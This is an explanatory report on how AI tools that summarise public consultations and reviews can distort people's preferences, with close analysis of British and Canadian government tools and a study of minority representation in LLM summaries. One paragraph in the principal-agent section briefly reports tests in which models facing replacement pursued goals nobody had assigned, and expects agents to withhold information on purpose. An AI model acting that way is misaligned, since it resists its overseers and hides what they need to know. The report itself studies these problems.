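# Whether AI reviewers and summarisers that mediate human decisions distort the preferences they convey

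## How an AI system can come between a person's preference and a decision

An AI intermediary stands between what a person wants or says and whoever decides on it. Most are large language models (LLMs). Government departments use them to sort replies to public consultations, scientists use them to write reviews of papers, and AI developers use them to grade other AI systems. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) surveyed projects that apply LLMs to democratic decisions and found them in four roles: summarising what people submit, aggregating opinions into shared statements, representing individuals by predicting their preferences, and facilitating discussion. In each role, someone relies on the system's output, which may not match what people meant.

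### One objection on its way to an official

Suppose a council plans a 24-hour bus lane, and a shopkeeper on the route writes to the consultation: "I object. The lane will stop deliveries to my shop, and nothing should start until you move the school crossing."

Suppose the council's software works like the tool in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). Several LLMs go through all the responses and propose a list of themes. People read a random sample of responses and correct the list. The LLMs then label every response with the themes it mentions, and a label counts only if a majority of them agree on it. The tool produces a table showing how common each theme was. Suppose also that another model turns the table into a summary, and yet another shortens the summary to a page for the official who decides.

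The shopkeeper's comment can change at every step. The list of themes may include "loading and parking" but not the crossing, which would leave out her condition. The labelling adds one to the count for loading and parking, which does not record how strongly she feels. The summary might read "some businesses raised concerns about access", and the briefing might read "feedback was mixed, with parking the main issue". An official could read the briefing carefully without learning that anyone had set a condition.

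Councils do stack summaries in this way. The Digital Planning Directory describes a consultation on parking charges in Bath and North East Somerset, for which a contractor produced summaries of all comments over 50 words, a three-page report on each of eleven questions, and a "summary of summaries". A model may also have helped write a comment before the council received it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes LLMs as political intermediaries partly because citizens use them to put their own political views into words.

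In this report, a principal is a person or group, such as the shopkeeper, whose preference, judgement or account has to reach the decision. An intermediary is a system that summarises, judges or acts for a principal, so that the decision rests on its output. When intermediaries form a chain, with each working from the previous one's output, each is called a layer. Fidelity is how closely what reaches the decision matches what the principal said or wanted.

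Fidelity depends on whether decision-makers hear a preference accurately, not on whether they act on it. Kirklees Council approved a 24-hour bus lane despite strong objections from residents, according to the BBC's *Call for cancellation of 'absurd' 24-hour bus lane*. If the council heard those objections in full before overruling them, no fidelity was lost.

### What an intermediary carries

The shopkeeper's objection is a preference. She is the authority on it, so anyone who doubts a summary of it can in principle ask her. (An agent that acts for her over time raises the further question of whether it should mirror her wishes or serve her interests.)

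Other intermediaries convey a judgement of quality, such as a scientist's opinion of a paper or a rater's choice between two answers. They can distort that judgement by misreporting what the person thought or by replacing the person's criteria with others. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that criteria had been replaced in reviews for a large machine-learning conference, where LLM-written reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance than human-written ones did.

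The third kind of content an AI system may convey is a factual account, such as what a witness says happened or what a patient reports. A transcript often exists, so a checker can compare the summary with it without asking anybody's opinion. The comparison shows only whether the summary matches the account, not whether the account was true.

A comment can contain both a preference ("I object") and a factual claim ("the lane will stop deliveries"), and a tool may convey one accurately while distorting the other.

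### The kinds of distortion

The same consultation supplies an example of each kind.

| Kind of distortion | What people wrote | What reaches the official |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "It will block my deliveries and slow down ambulances." | "One respondent mentioned deliveries." |
| Changed weight between views | 80 comments against the lane, 20 for it | "Residents were divided." |
| Softened wording | "This will finish my business." | "A trader expressed some concern." |
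| Invented content | "I object to the lane." | "A resident would prefer a lane at peak hours only." |
| A requirement turned into a suggestion | "Do not start until you move the crossing." | "The council may wish to review the crossing." |

A check for false statements will not catch an omission if every statement in the output is true. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three models rewrite about 2,000 news articles, once as summaries and once as stories told by an assigned narrator. Other models then checked the rewrites for distortions, such as leaving out who committed a harmful act ("the army burned the village" becoming "the village burned") or no longer connecting a stated cause to its effect. Of the 1,445 stories also audited claim by claim, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the source, but 34% of those 562 had a detected distortion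 of who was responsible for what. That percentage depends on how strict the judging is, since two judges agreed on such a distortion in only 27 of the 562. Summaries also did far better than stories on this measure.

Park and colleagues list another fault, close to invention, in which a summary drops an attribution such as "police said" and states the claim as fact. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in summaries of conversations, has a category for the same fault. A summary with this fault would present the shopkeeper's fear about deliveries as a finding. That might even help her, but the summary would still be less faithful to what she said.

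A summary can misrepresent how much support each opinion has without saying anything false, because leaving out a few small groups is enough to make the remaining view look general. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gathered 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and found that LLM summaries tended to under-represent minority stances.

The evidence on softening is more indirect. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an LLM as they pleased. Among those who had the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of that gap may reflect the kind of people who chose to use it heavily. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted words of obligation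 in large bodies of text. They found that AI writing uses "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than human writing, but uses more formal words such as "must" and "cannot" at least as often. They studied text that models wrote from scratch, so their counts give a reason to check whether summaries soften demands but don't prove that they do.

A requirement that becomes a suggestion deserves its own row because the requirement is still mentioned but no longer presented as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that finds a security approval missing, which means a document must not leave the company. The note to the next AI agent still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality. That agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway. A search of the note for the word "approval" would still find it. Sun and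 colleagues propose testing whether the information still restricts what the next agent may do.

### Random error and systematic drift

An intermediary that makes mistakes is not necessarily one that distorts a decision. Much depends on whether the mistakes lean the same way.

Suppose a tool scores each comment from 0 to 10 for strength of opposition, and its error on comment *i* is *b* + *u*ᵢ. The first part, *b*, is systematic drift, which is the same for every comment. The second part, *u*ᵢ, is random error, which varies around zero with a typical size of *σ*, independently from comment to comment. Averaging over *n* comments shrinks the random part to about *σ*/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. With *σ* = 2 and 1,000 comments, random error moves the average by about 0.06 of a point. If the tool also scores every comment half a point too low, that lowers the average by half a point, however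 many comments are included.

Averaging over many cases reduces random error, but this helps only people who use the average. When each case is decided separately, as with an asylum claim or a submitted paper, the person concerned bears the full effect of a random error.

Telling the two apart requires looking at the direction of many errors at once. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with 86 essays on self-driving cars, which students wrote in 2021 and revised after expert feedback. They gave the same drafts and feedback to three LLMs, then converted every text into a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and nearly all in one direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. In some examples, the models' revisions tilted the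 writer's conclusion in favour of the cars. The experiment covers one topic and tests editing rather than summarising, and a shift in such a space can reflect style as well as meaning. But the pattern is consistent with drift, and it appeared in models from three different companies.

A common safeguard is to have several LLMs vote on each label, and the Department for Transport found that this improved its tool's performance. Voting removes errors that the models make independently but not biases they share, and it can make the tool less likely to recognise themes in unusual comments. If three models each independently have a 40% chance of recognising an oddly phrased theme, a majority will recognise it about 35% of the time. With fifteen models, the figure falls to about 21%.

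### Drift without a motive

Economists usually explain why delegated work goes wrong as a principal-agent problem, in which one party hires another to act for it, but the hired party has its own aims and knows things the first does not. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate this with a goldmine that yields either $2,000 or $500. The chance of the higher yield is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he slacks. The owner sees the gold but not the effort. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he slacks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the higher yield gives the miner a reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

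The miner's unseen slacking is an example of hidden action, also called moral hazard. In hidden information, also called adverse selection, the agent conceals something before the deal, as the seller of a bad used car does. Agency loss is the difference between what the principal wanted and what the principal got.

An LLM that summarises consultation responses can serve its principal, the person it acts for, badly even though it has no motive to shirk. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, attribute this to three gaps. First, nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve complaints quickly closes them without resolving them. Second, the agent works from material that the principal never sees. Third, the principal sees the results but not the steps that led to them. Bonuses can't close these gaps, so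 the remaining remedies are to check the system's work and limit what it may do. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise holds that an AI agent with no values of its own can still diverge from its principal because of a badly specified objective or unequal information.

Rauba and colleagues disagree about the motive. They cite tests in which models facing replacement pursued goals nobody had assigned, and they expect some AI agents to withhold information on purpose. If they are right, the problem is worse, but the shopkeeper's condition can also get lost unintentionally, in at least three ways.

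An AI system's training is one thing that can come between a person's preference and a decision. A model picks up habits of phrasing from its training text and from people's ratings of its answers, and it applies those habits to calm and furious comments alike. Hart and colleagues attribute the shortage of "have to" in AI text to training material that contains a lot of formal, edited prose.

An AI system can also distort preferences by compressing them. A one-page summary of 1,000 comments has to leave some out, and a system instructed to keep what is common always drops rare views first. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues of governments in general that whatever does the compressing determines what the institution learns. When there are several layers of summary, a later layer cannot restore what an earlier one dropped because it never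 received the original, and small losses at each layer can compound.

A vague brief is the remaining way an AI system can come between a preference and a decision. "Summarise the main concerns" doesn't specify whether a condition from one resident counts as a main concern, so the answer depends on the model's defaults. A more precise brief can settle this. The Department for Transport, for example, has its tool list rare themes, which it calls "golden insights", separately from the main ones.

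The economic model doesn't fully fit these cases because it assumes that the principal does the hiring. Here, the council chose the tool, wrote the brief and is the only party able to check the work, but the shopkeeper bears the loss. LaCroix treats this as a source of misalignment in its own right, since a system can serve one group of principals well at another's expense. A council that wanted a short, tidy summary may be satisfied with one that leaves the shopkeeper worse off.

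### Compared with what, and who would notice

Whether an intermediary does harm depends on the alternative. Every summary loses something from the original words, but an AI summary may still compare well with a human one. Lazar and Manuali think it plausible that civil servants' analysis of large consultations loses information and is biased, because people cannot reliably process that much text. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed how a British government tool had sorted responses on benefit reform into themes, and the tool's sorting resembled the reviewers' more than the reviewers' resembled one another's. This is a good result compared with human sorters, but it does not test for what the tool and the sorters both leave out, such as a condition that fits none of the themes.

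Without an AI summary, officials sometimes wouldn't consider the public's comments at all. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes how Colombia's government published its final AI roadmap six days after public consultation closed. The roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, though the government said that citizens' comments had improved it. When nobody would read the comments themselves, a mediocre summary that somebody does read may carry more of the public's views into a decision.

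The other question for each case is who could notice a loss. The shopkeeper will probably never see the briefing, and the official who reads it does not see her comment. The *AI Public Disclosure Statement* from TfL, London's transport authority, tells respondents that AI may analyse and summarise their comments, but it does not show what became of a particular comment. Noveck goes further, asking for a trail from each conclusion back to the comments behind it and a way for the people represented to contest that conclusion.

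Even a person who sees the output may accept it. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy LLM users reported that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote unaided were with theirs.

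## Public consultations analysed by AI in Britain and Canada

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Civil servants or contractors traditionally read and sort the free-text answers by hand, which can take months. Two AI tools now do much of this sorting. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the government, built Consult for any department to use. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, and has used it on about 200,000 responses.

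### How the tools turn answers into a report

With both tools, models propose themes, officials edit them, models assign each response to the edited themes, and officials write the report. *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the models' steps in more detail. A model first labels each response as for or against the proposal. Further prompts are used to have a model list the themes in batches of responses, merge duplicates, and reword any theme that takes a side so that it is neutral. Once the list is final, a model marks the themes that each response mentions and gives a reason for each choice.

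Neutral wording makes themes easier to count, but it separates the topic from the opinion. In the bus lane example, "the lane will kill local shops" might become "effect on local businesses", which would also fit a comment from a café owner who expects more customers. The for-or-against label would still distinguish the two comments, but it would not show how strongly each person feels.

Officials can merge, split, rename or add themes. In a Scottish trial of Consult, for example, they split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one theme for each characteristic. They can also remove themes they consider unimportant for policy, so any view lost at this stage was removed by an official rather than a model. CAT's users take between one and five hours to read every 100 responses in the random sample.

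CAT's models then vote on each label. Officials write the report from the resulting table and go back to the responses for quotations. The transport department's guidance encourages them to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt", because people choose whether to respond and any coding contains errors. This avoids false precision, but readers can't tell whether "dominant" means four in ten people or nine in ten.

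### The Scottish trial and the F1 score

Most evaluations of these tools report an F1 score, which measures how closely the tool's themes match a person's. It combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose, with recall, the share of the person's themes that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer ticks "deliveries" and "school crossing" for the shopkeeper's comment and the tool ticks only "deliveries", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The score would be the same if the tool had ticked only "school crossing", so F1 doesn't measure which theme mattered more to her. Evaluators calculate F1 for each response and average the results.

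The Scottish trial used a live consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with about 2,000 respondents. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had assigned. The average F1 score was 0.76, and the officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier test, two reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other.

Reviewers added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times, so by their standard Consult missed themes more than twice as often as it assigned them wrongly.

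The corrections also clustered on a few themes. On one question, theme A accounted for 84 of the 148 removals and theme B for 70 of the 216 additions, which moved B ahead of A into first place. Consult had counted 318 mentions of A and 277 of B, but the corrected counts were 250 and 329. The Incubator for AI calls the effect on rankings negligible because no theme on that question moved more than one place, but an official using Consult's uncorrected table would have misidentified the most common concern.

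### Themes that never reach the list

A model can't assign a response to a theme that isn't on the list. In the Scottish trial, Consult could label such a response "Other", but it did so only 47 times, while reviewers did so 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given" because they judged that the person had given one.

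Some of the 793 labels were mistakes, and reviewers used others only to mark negative comments. In retrospect, the reviewers felt that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, and that Consult and the officials had lost them while shortening it. They advised other departments to trust the original themes more and change them less.

In a later evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions, the reviewers, but not Consult, could report a missing theme by choosing "None of the above". They did so for 4.5% of answers, or roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 in the main phase. The Incubator for AI took this low rate as reassurance that the list of themes had no common gaps. The evaluation also found that Consult barely changed the ranking of themes, but that comparison excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers.

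The transport department tested theme-finding more directly. Without human help, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified in the same responses, or 75%. In a separate labelling test, CAT worked from the human-made list and found 90% of the themes people had assigned to each response. If every theme were equally common, the two steps together would preserve about two-thirds of theme mentions (0.75 × 0.90). Officials are supposed to recover the missing themes when they review the results.

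That review works well for common themes. In one of the department's examples, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each in at least 5% of responses. Reading 120 responses at random gives officials a 95% chance of seeing every theme. But if only five of the 5,000 people mention the school crossing, the sample has about an 11% chance of including any of them.

CAT's separate list of rare themes might still include the crossing. The department reports that CAT found 90% of the rare themes on the final lists, but officials made those lists by editing the ones CAT produced. The 90% figure therefore doesn't account for rare themes that both CAT and the officials missed.

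### The claim of 83% against 55%

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales in 2025, received 50,114 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult's themes matched those of one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other 55% of the time. The government concluded that Consult was at least as accurate and reliable as people.

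In this comparison, Consult could match either of the two expert groups, while each group could match only the other. A third group of experts would also have scored higher if judged as Consult was. If it matched each of the other two groups on 55% of responses, and all three agreed on 40%, it would match at least one of them on 55 + 55 − 40 = 70%. If all three agreed on fewer responses, the figure could be as high as 77.5%.

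The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses, which allows a fairer comparison with the human benchmark of 55%. If those are the rates for the two groups, Consult's lead is between 9 and 14 percentage points, not 28. If all the percentages also come from the same sample, both groups matched Consult on about half of the responses (64 + 69 − 83 = 50). Consult has a similar lead in F1 scores, with 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

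The news site Think Digital Partners (2025) left out the words "one or both" when it reported that Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time. Its readers could not tell from the report that the two percentages measured different things.

The Independent Water Commission (2025) received only 1,605 responses through its official platform, while about 96% of all responses came through campaigns run by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage. Officials used Consult for free-text answers to the official questions, and merged in campaign answers where the questions matched. Policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. Long technical submissions probably need that attention, but as a result the tool's errors mostly affect members of the public.

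The 22 hours of checking can't have covered most of the answers individually. In the two other live evaluations, reviewers took medians of 19 and 23 seconds per answer. At those speeds, reviewers could check about 3,400 to 4,200 answers in 22 hours.

### Whether reviewers saw the tool's answer first

In all three live evaluations of Consult, reviewers saw its suggested themes and changed those they disagreed with. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who accepts Consult's suggestions after only a glance also counts as agreeing with it.

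| Test | Did people see the tool's labels first? | Tool against people | People against one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, early test | Apparently not | 62% identical to a supervisor's labels | 70–73% identical to the same supervisor's |
| Consult, Scotland | Yes | F1 0.76 | Not measured in this trial |
| Consult, water review | Yes | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74 |
| Consult, work and pensions | Yes | F1 0.816 | F1 0.710 |
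| CAT, blind test | No | F1 0.75 | Measured on another scale |
| CAT, live use | Yes | F1 0.93 | Measured on another scale |

Anchoring raises the agreement between reviewers too, since both start from the same ticks, but it raises their agreement with the tool by more. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of Consult's suggestions without thinking and judges the rest independently. Suppose also that Consult is exactly as good as a person, so that any two independent judgements, whether human or AI, are identical for half of the responses. A reviewer will then match Consult on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of responses. Two reviewers will match each other on:

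0.3² + (2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5) + (0.7² × 0.5) = 54.5%

The terms cover cases where both reviewers accept the suggestion, only one does, or neither does. These results are very close to the water review's 64–69% and 55%, even though Consult has no real advantage in the example. The 30% is invented, and the actual reviewers may have been far more careful, but the published figures do not rule out this explanation.

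The work and pensions evaluation scored human reviewers and Consult on different answers. It covered 87,738 answers to a consultation on health and disability benefits, which 125 reviewers checked in two phases. In the first, two reviewers separately checked each of 17,000 answers, and the human score of 0.710 comes from this phase. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. In the second phase, which produced Consult's score of 0.816, a single reviewer checked each of 70,738 answers. Consult's score may therefore also reflect a better list of themes.

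In the first phase, according to the annex, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against human reviewers on answers submitted through a campaign website, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86 on such answers. Consult looks far better than people if its second-phase score is compared with the reviewers' first-phase score, but it did slightly worse than them within the first phase. This weakens the finding that Consult resembled reviewers more than they resembled one another.

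Only the transport department published separate results for people who had and hadn't seen the labels from its tool, CAT. In the blind test, people labelled about 9,100 responses to 11 questions without seeing CAT's labels, and CAT scored 0.75 against theirs. In live use, social researchers corrected CAT's labels on 720 responses, and it scored 0.93 against the corrected versions. Most of the difference came from precision, which rose from 0.71 to 0.96. People working without CAT's labels often didn't choose the themes that CAT chose, but researchers who saw CAT's themes already ticked left nearly all of them in place.

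Anchoring may not explain the whole difference. The two tests used different questions, and most of the people in the blind test were paid online workers, who may have missed themes that CAT correctly found. CAT also improved during the pilots.

People working without AI may show the same effect. When two of the department's researchers separately labelled the same 50 responses, their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance. On two other questions, one researcher labelled all the responses and the other reviewed a tenth of them. Their agreement was then 0.99, apparently on the same scale.

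### Agreement between people as a benchmark

Comparing a tool with human coders makes sense because people often disagree about which themes a comment contains, and nobody can be certain who is right. But how demanding the comparison is depends on the coders. On eight questions in CAT's blind test, the online workers' agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was only 0.34 to 0.54. CAT's agreement with the workers was slightly higher, at 0.37 to 0.56, but the workers did not set a demanding standard.

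The benchmark was higher for the question that the department's own researchers had labelled separately. Their agreement with each other was 0.77, but CAT's agreement with the human labels was 0.60. That result is based on 50 responses.

The early test of Consult in DSIT's record supports the same conclusion. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the labels they considered correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's labels exactly 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two policy advisers. Consult was then using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models are much stronger, so a repeat of the test might favour Consult. The policy advisers made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, on 29 of 1,200 responses, and Consult made none.

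Agreement is also a poor guide to the direction of errors, which matters more for a tool that treats every response in the same way. In the work and pensions evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult had again missed more themes than it wrongly assigned. CAT, by contrast, assigned more themes than people did in its blind test. A department that switched from Consult to CAT could therefore see the counts for many themes rise without any change in public opinion.

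### Accuracy for different groups

A tool might also work less well for people who write in slang or in a second language. The transport department tested this with about 1,200 online workers, who answered three questions and gave their age, disability status, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. It found no evidence that CAT was systematically less accurate for any group. CAT's F1 score was about 0.03 higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. It was 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

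Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that the department had found CAT to be "systematically less accurate" for specific groups. The department had used those words to say it was testing whether this was true, but the article left out the "whether".

The department acknowledges that the test had limits. People who do paid online work probably have better English and computer skills than the public as a whole. Only 11 participants were aged 70 or over, and only seven had no formal qualifications. The test also covered only the labelling of responses, so CAT might still overlook some groups' concerns when it proposes themes.

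In the work and pensions evaluation, Consult scored about the same for respondents who reported a disability or health condition (0.819) as for those who did not (0.815). But reviewers had seen Consult's labels, so any bias that they also accepted would not show up in the scores.

### The Canadian consultation and the official summary

None of these agreement scores covers the report that officials write at the end, which could misrepresent an accurate table. Themes alone may also not be enough to write from. According to the Incubator for AI, officials who used Consult's theme-finding software on 800 responses about digital inclusion still had to read every response to write the full report.

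The Canadian government used four AI models to read 64,600 responses to its consultation on AI. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared the official summary with 32 published expert reports. His *An Illusion of Consensus* (February 2026) found that the summary had softened hard advice.

Geist compared what the experts wrote with what the government published, which can reveal losses that a test of theme labels would miss.

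Models and officials both worked on the published summary, and either could have softened the advice. Officials have their own reasons to describe criticism gently, with or without AI. To show where the softening happened, the government would need to publish the models' unedited output alongside the final text. Readers could then check whether a firm recommendation was already weaker in the models' output or became weaker only when officials edited it. Finding out whether the models made the softening worse would also require a summary that officials wrote without AI.

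Geist also used AI summaries of the expert reports, so his comparison could understate the government's softening if those summaries softened the advice too, or overstate it if they sharpened the advice. The experts' reports are public, so readers can check particular examples against the original wording. The comparison covers only the experts' advice and doesn't show whether the public's 64,600 responses were softened in the same way.

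### Screening out machine-written responses

Before anyone looks for themes, officials have to decide which responses to count. Britain's 2023 consultation on vaping received 118,756 responses, and the government excluded 90,835 of them as machine-made. The exclusions left 27,921, less than a quarter of the total, and reversed the apparent result.

Hypothetically, if 60% of the remaining responses supported a measure and only 30% of the excluded ones did, support would be 37% before screening and 60% after it. Labelling errors in the British evaluations typically moved a theme by a place or so in the rankings, whereas a screening decision on this scale can turn a majority into a minority.

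Excluding the responses may have made the result much more faithful to public opinion. If machines produced them, they did not represent real individuals, and counting them would have let whoever ran the machines outvote thousands of people. But screening can also remove responses from real people, such as those who used AI to phrase their views or copied a campaign's wording, and their preferences would then be missing from every later step. In the vaping consultation, according to the Department for Transport, those steps included topic modelling, which uses software to group similar comments, and health officials read sample quotations to name the topics.

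Officials can report doubtful responses separately instead of counting them in full or discarding them. The Independent Water Commission received 970 responses based on a single template from the campaign group WildFish and reported them separately from the answers to its own questions. A department that suspects automation could likewise publish results with and without the suspect responses. It could also contact a random sample of the people behind the excluded responses to estimate how many were genuine.

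## Summaries of thousands of opinions and the minorities they leave out

In the British consultation tools, models sort the responses and officials write the report. A large language model can also read every response and write the summary itself. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and two other universities tested how well such summaries represent people with unusual opinions in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, first posted in October 2025 and revised in February 2026. They call their collection of opinions and ratings DeliberationBank.

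### How 4,500 people rated 750 summaries

The researchers surveyed 3,000 people in the United States, with 300 answering each of ten questions. Five questions had two opposing sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed the person's life. Five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of samples of the answers. The researchers instructed them to write "an overall summary" with percentages instead of counts, and did not mention rare views.

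Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how much it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They also compared it with a second summary on the same question.

The raters scored the models' summaries of other people's opinions. A high rating for representativeness therefore means that someone from the same population as the contributors recognised their own view in the summary. It doesn't show that the summary kept any particular contributor's opinion.

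To compare more models than people could rate, the researchers trained a scoring model, DeliberationJudge, on the human ratings. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts how that person would rate the summary. They used it to score summaries from 18 LLMs against every opinion that had gone into them. GPT-5 Mini came first with an average of 0.622 out of 1, and a very small Qwen model came last with 0.550. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

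### Two definitions of a minority

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. They counted only those who answered "yes", rather than "no" or "I'm not sure", as a minority.

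The second definition is based on how unusual an opinion's meaning is, not on how people see themselves. Software turned each opinion into an embedding, a point in a space of meanings like the one Abdulhai and colleagues used for essays. The researchers sorted the tariff opinions into positive, negative and neutral, and the opinions on AI into eight topics. Within each group, they compared how crowded the space was around each opinion with how crowded it was around its 20 nearest neighbours. An opinion is an outlier if the space around it is much emptier than the space around its neighbours. On tariffs, they took the most outlying 10% of each group, 108 opinions in all.

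These definitions pick out almost entirely different people. The researchers measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the groups are identical and 0 if they share no members. The similarity was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI.

The published "intersection rate" of 0.018 for tariffs also helps to show how weakly being an outlier is related to describing oneself as a minority. If it means that 18 of the 1,000 people were in both groups, then 200 were in at least one (18 ÷ 0.09), and about 110 had described themselves as a minority. Two random groups of these sizes would share about 12 people. On these numbers, 17% of the outliers felt they were in a minority, compared with 10% of everyone else.

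In one of the researchers' examples, a person who described themselves as a minority was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, but many others had written the same thing. One outlier argued that tariffs were good for public discourse because they restarted conversations about race. Another outlier used AI to help brew kombucha. Neither outlier thought of themselves as a minority.

Neither definition of a minority matches the usual political one, the people on the less popular side. Because the researchers looked for outliers separately among those who viewed the tariffs positively and those who viewed them negatively, a typical supporter would not count as an outlier even if supporters were rare. People who say they differ from most may be on the less popular side or may only believe they are. The study therefore provides little direct evidence on whether summaries under-represent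 the smaller side of a two-sided dispute.

### How large the gaps are

The researchers compared the average representativeness score of each minority with that of everyone else. The minorities scored lower by these amounts:

| Group | Tariffs | How AI has changed life |
|---|---|---|
| People who say they differ from most | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Outliers in meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random groups of the same size as the outliers | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

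The first two rows are not directly comparable because 0.08 is the largest gap for any one model, while the outlier figures are averages across models. Applying the outlier method to all ten original questions gave a similar gap of about 0.036.

These numbers look tiny partly because of the scale. DeliberationJudge's scores run from 0 to 1, but the ratings from 1 to 5 take up only the middle half of that range, because the researchers stretched the scale to fit the comparisons between summaries. One step on the five-point scale is worth 0.125. The largest gap is about two-thirds of a step, the outlier gaps are a quarter to a third, and the gap for people who feel they are in a minority about AI is about a sixth.

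An average loss of a third of a step could mean that every outlier loses that amount, which is still not much, or that 8% of outliers drop from the top rating to the bottom one and the rest lose nothing. The second case would be far worse in a real consultation, because some people's views would be missing from the summary.

For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 LLMs were 0.05 to 0.1 apart on representativeness. Holding an unusual opinion therefore lowers a person's representativeness score by roughly half as much as having the worst model write the summary instead of the best.

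Every model tested represented self-described minorities less well than other people, and most also represented outliers less well. The direction of these gaps is more worrying than their size because the drift is systematic, so combining several models' summaries would not remove it.

### Whether rare views deserve equal space

A gap between groups in a summary is a fault only if a faithful summary would not have one. Researchers were debating what a fair summary should contain before LLMs took over the task. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) and *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) both describe an equal representation rule, which gives each group the same amount of space in the summary, and a proportional representation rule, which gives each group the share it had in the original material.

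Suppose 900 of 1,000 comments oppose a bus lane, 100 support it, and the summary has ten sentences. Equal representation gives each side five sentences, and an official would conclude that residents were evenly split. Proportional representation gives the opponents nine sentences and the supporters one, which is closer to the truth. But it leaves no room for very small groups, since five people out of 5,000 who mention a school crossing would get half a word in a 500-word summary.

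*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) raises a different objection, that the proportional rule ignores repetition. If the 900 opponents all make the same point, eight of the nine sentences about it are redundant. The paper proposes equal coverage, which means that a comment's content should be equally likely to be covered in the summary whichever group its author belongs to. One sentence could then cover all 900 opponents and leave room for the supporters' various reasons, though the official would also need the numbers to know which side was larger.

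DeliberationBank's comparison is close to a test of equal coverage, which a short summary will probably always fail to some extent. One sentence can cover hundreds of people who share a common opinion, but the kombucha brewer's opinion needs a separate sentence. The study compared the 18 LLMs only with one another, not with human writers, so it doesn't show that a careful civil servant would have left a smaller gap.

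The acceptable gap between a summary and the opinions it covers depends on what the summary is for. If officials want to know how much support a plan has, a view held by five people should carry almost no weight. If they want to find problems with the plan, it doesn't matter how many people noticed each one. American law is closer to the second purpose, since it requires federal agencies to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule.

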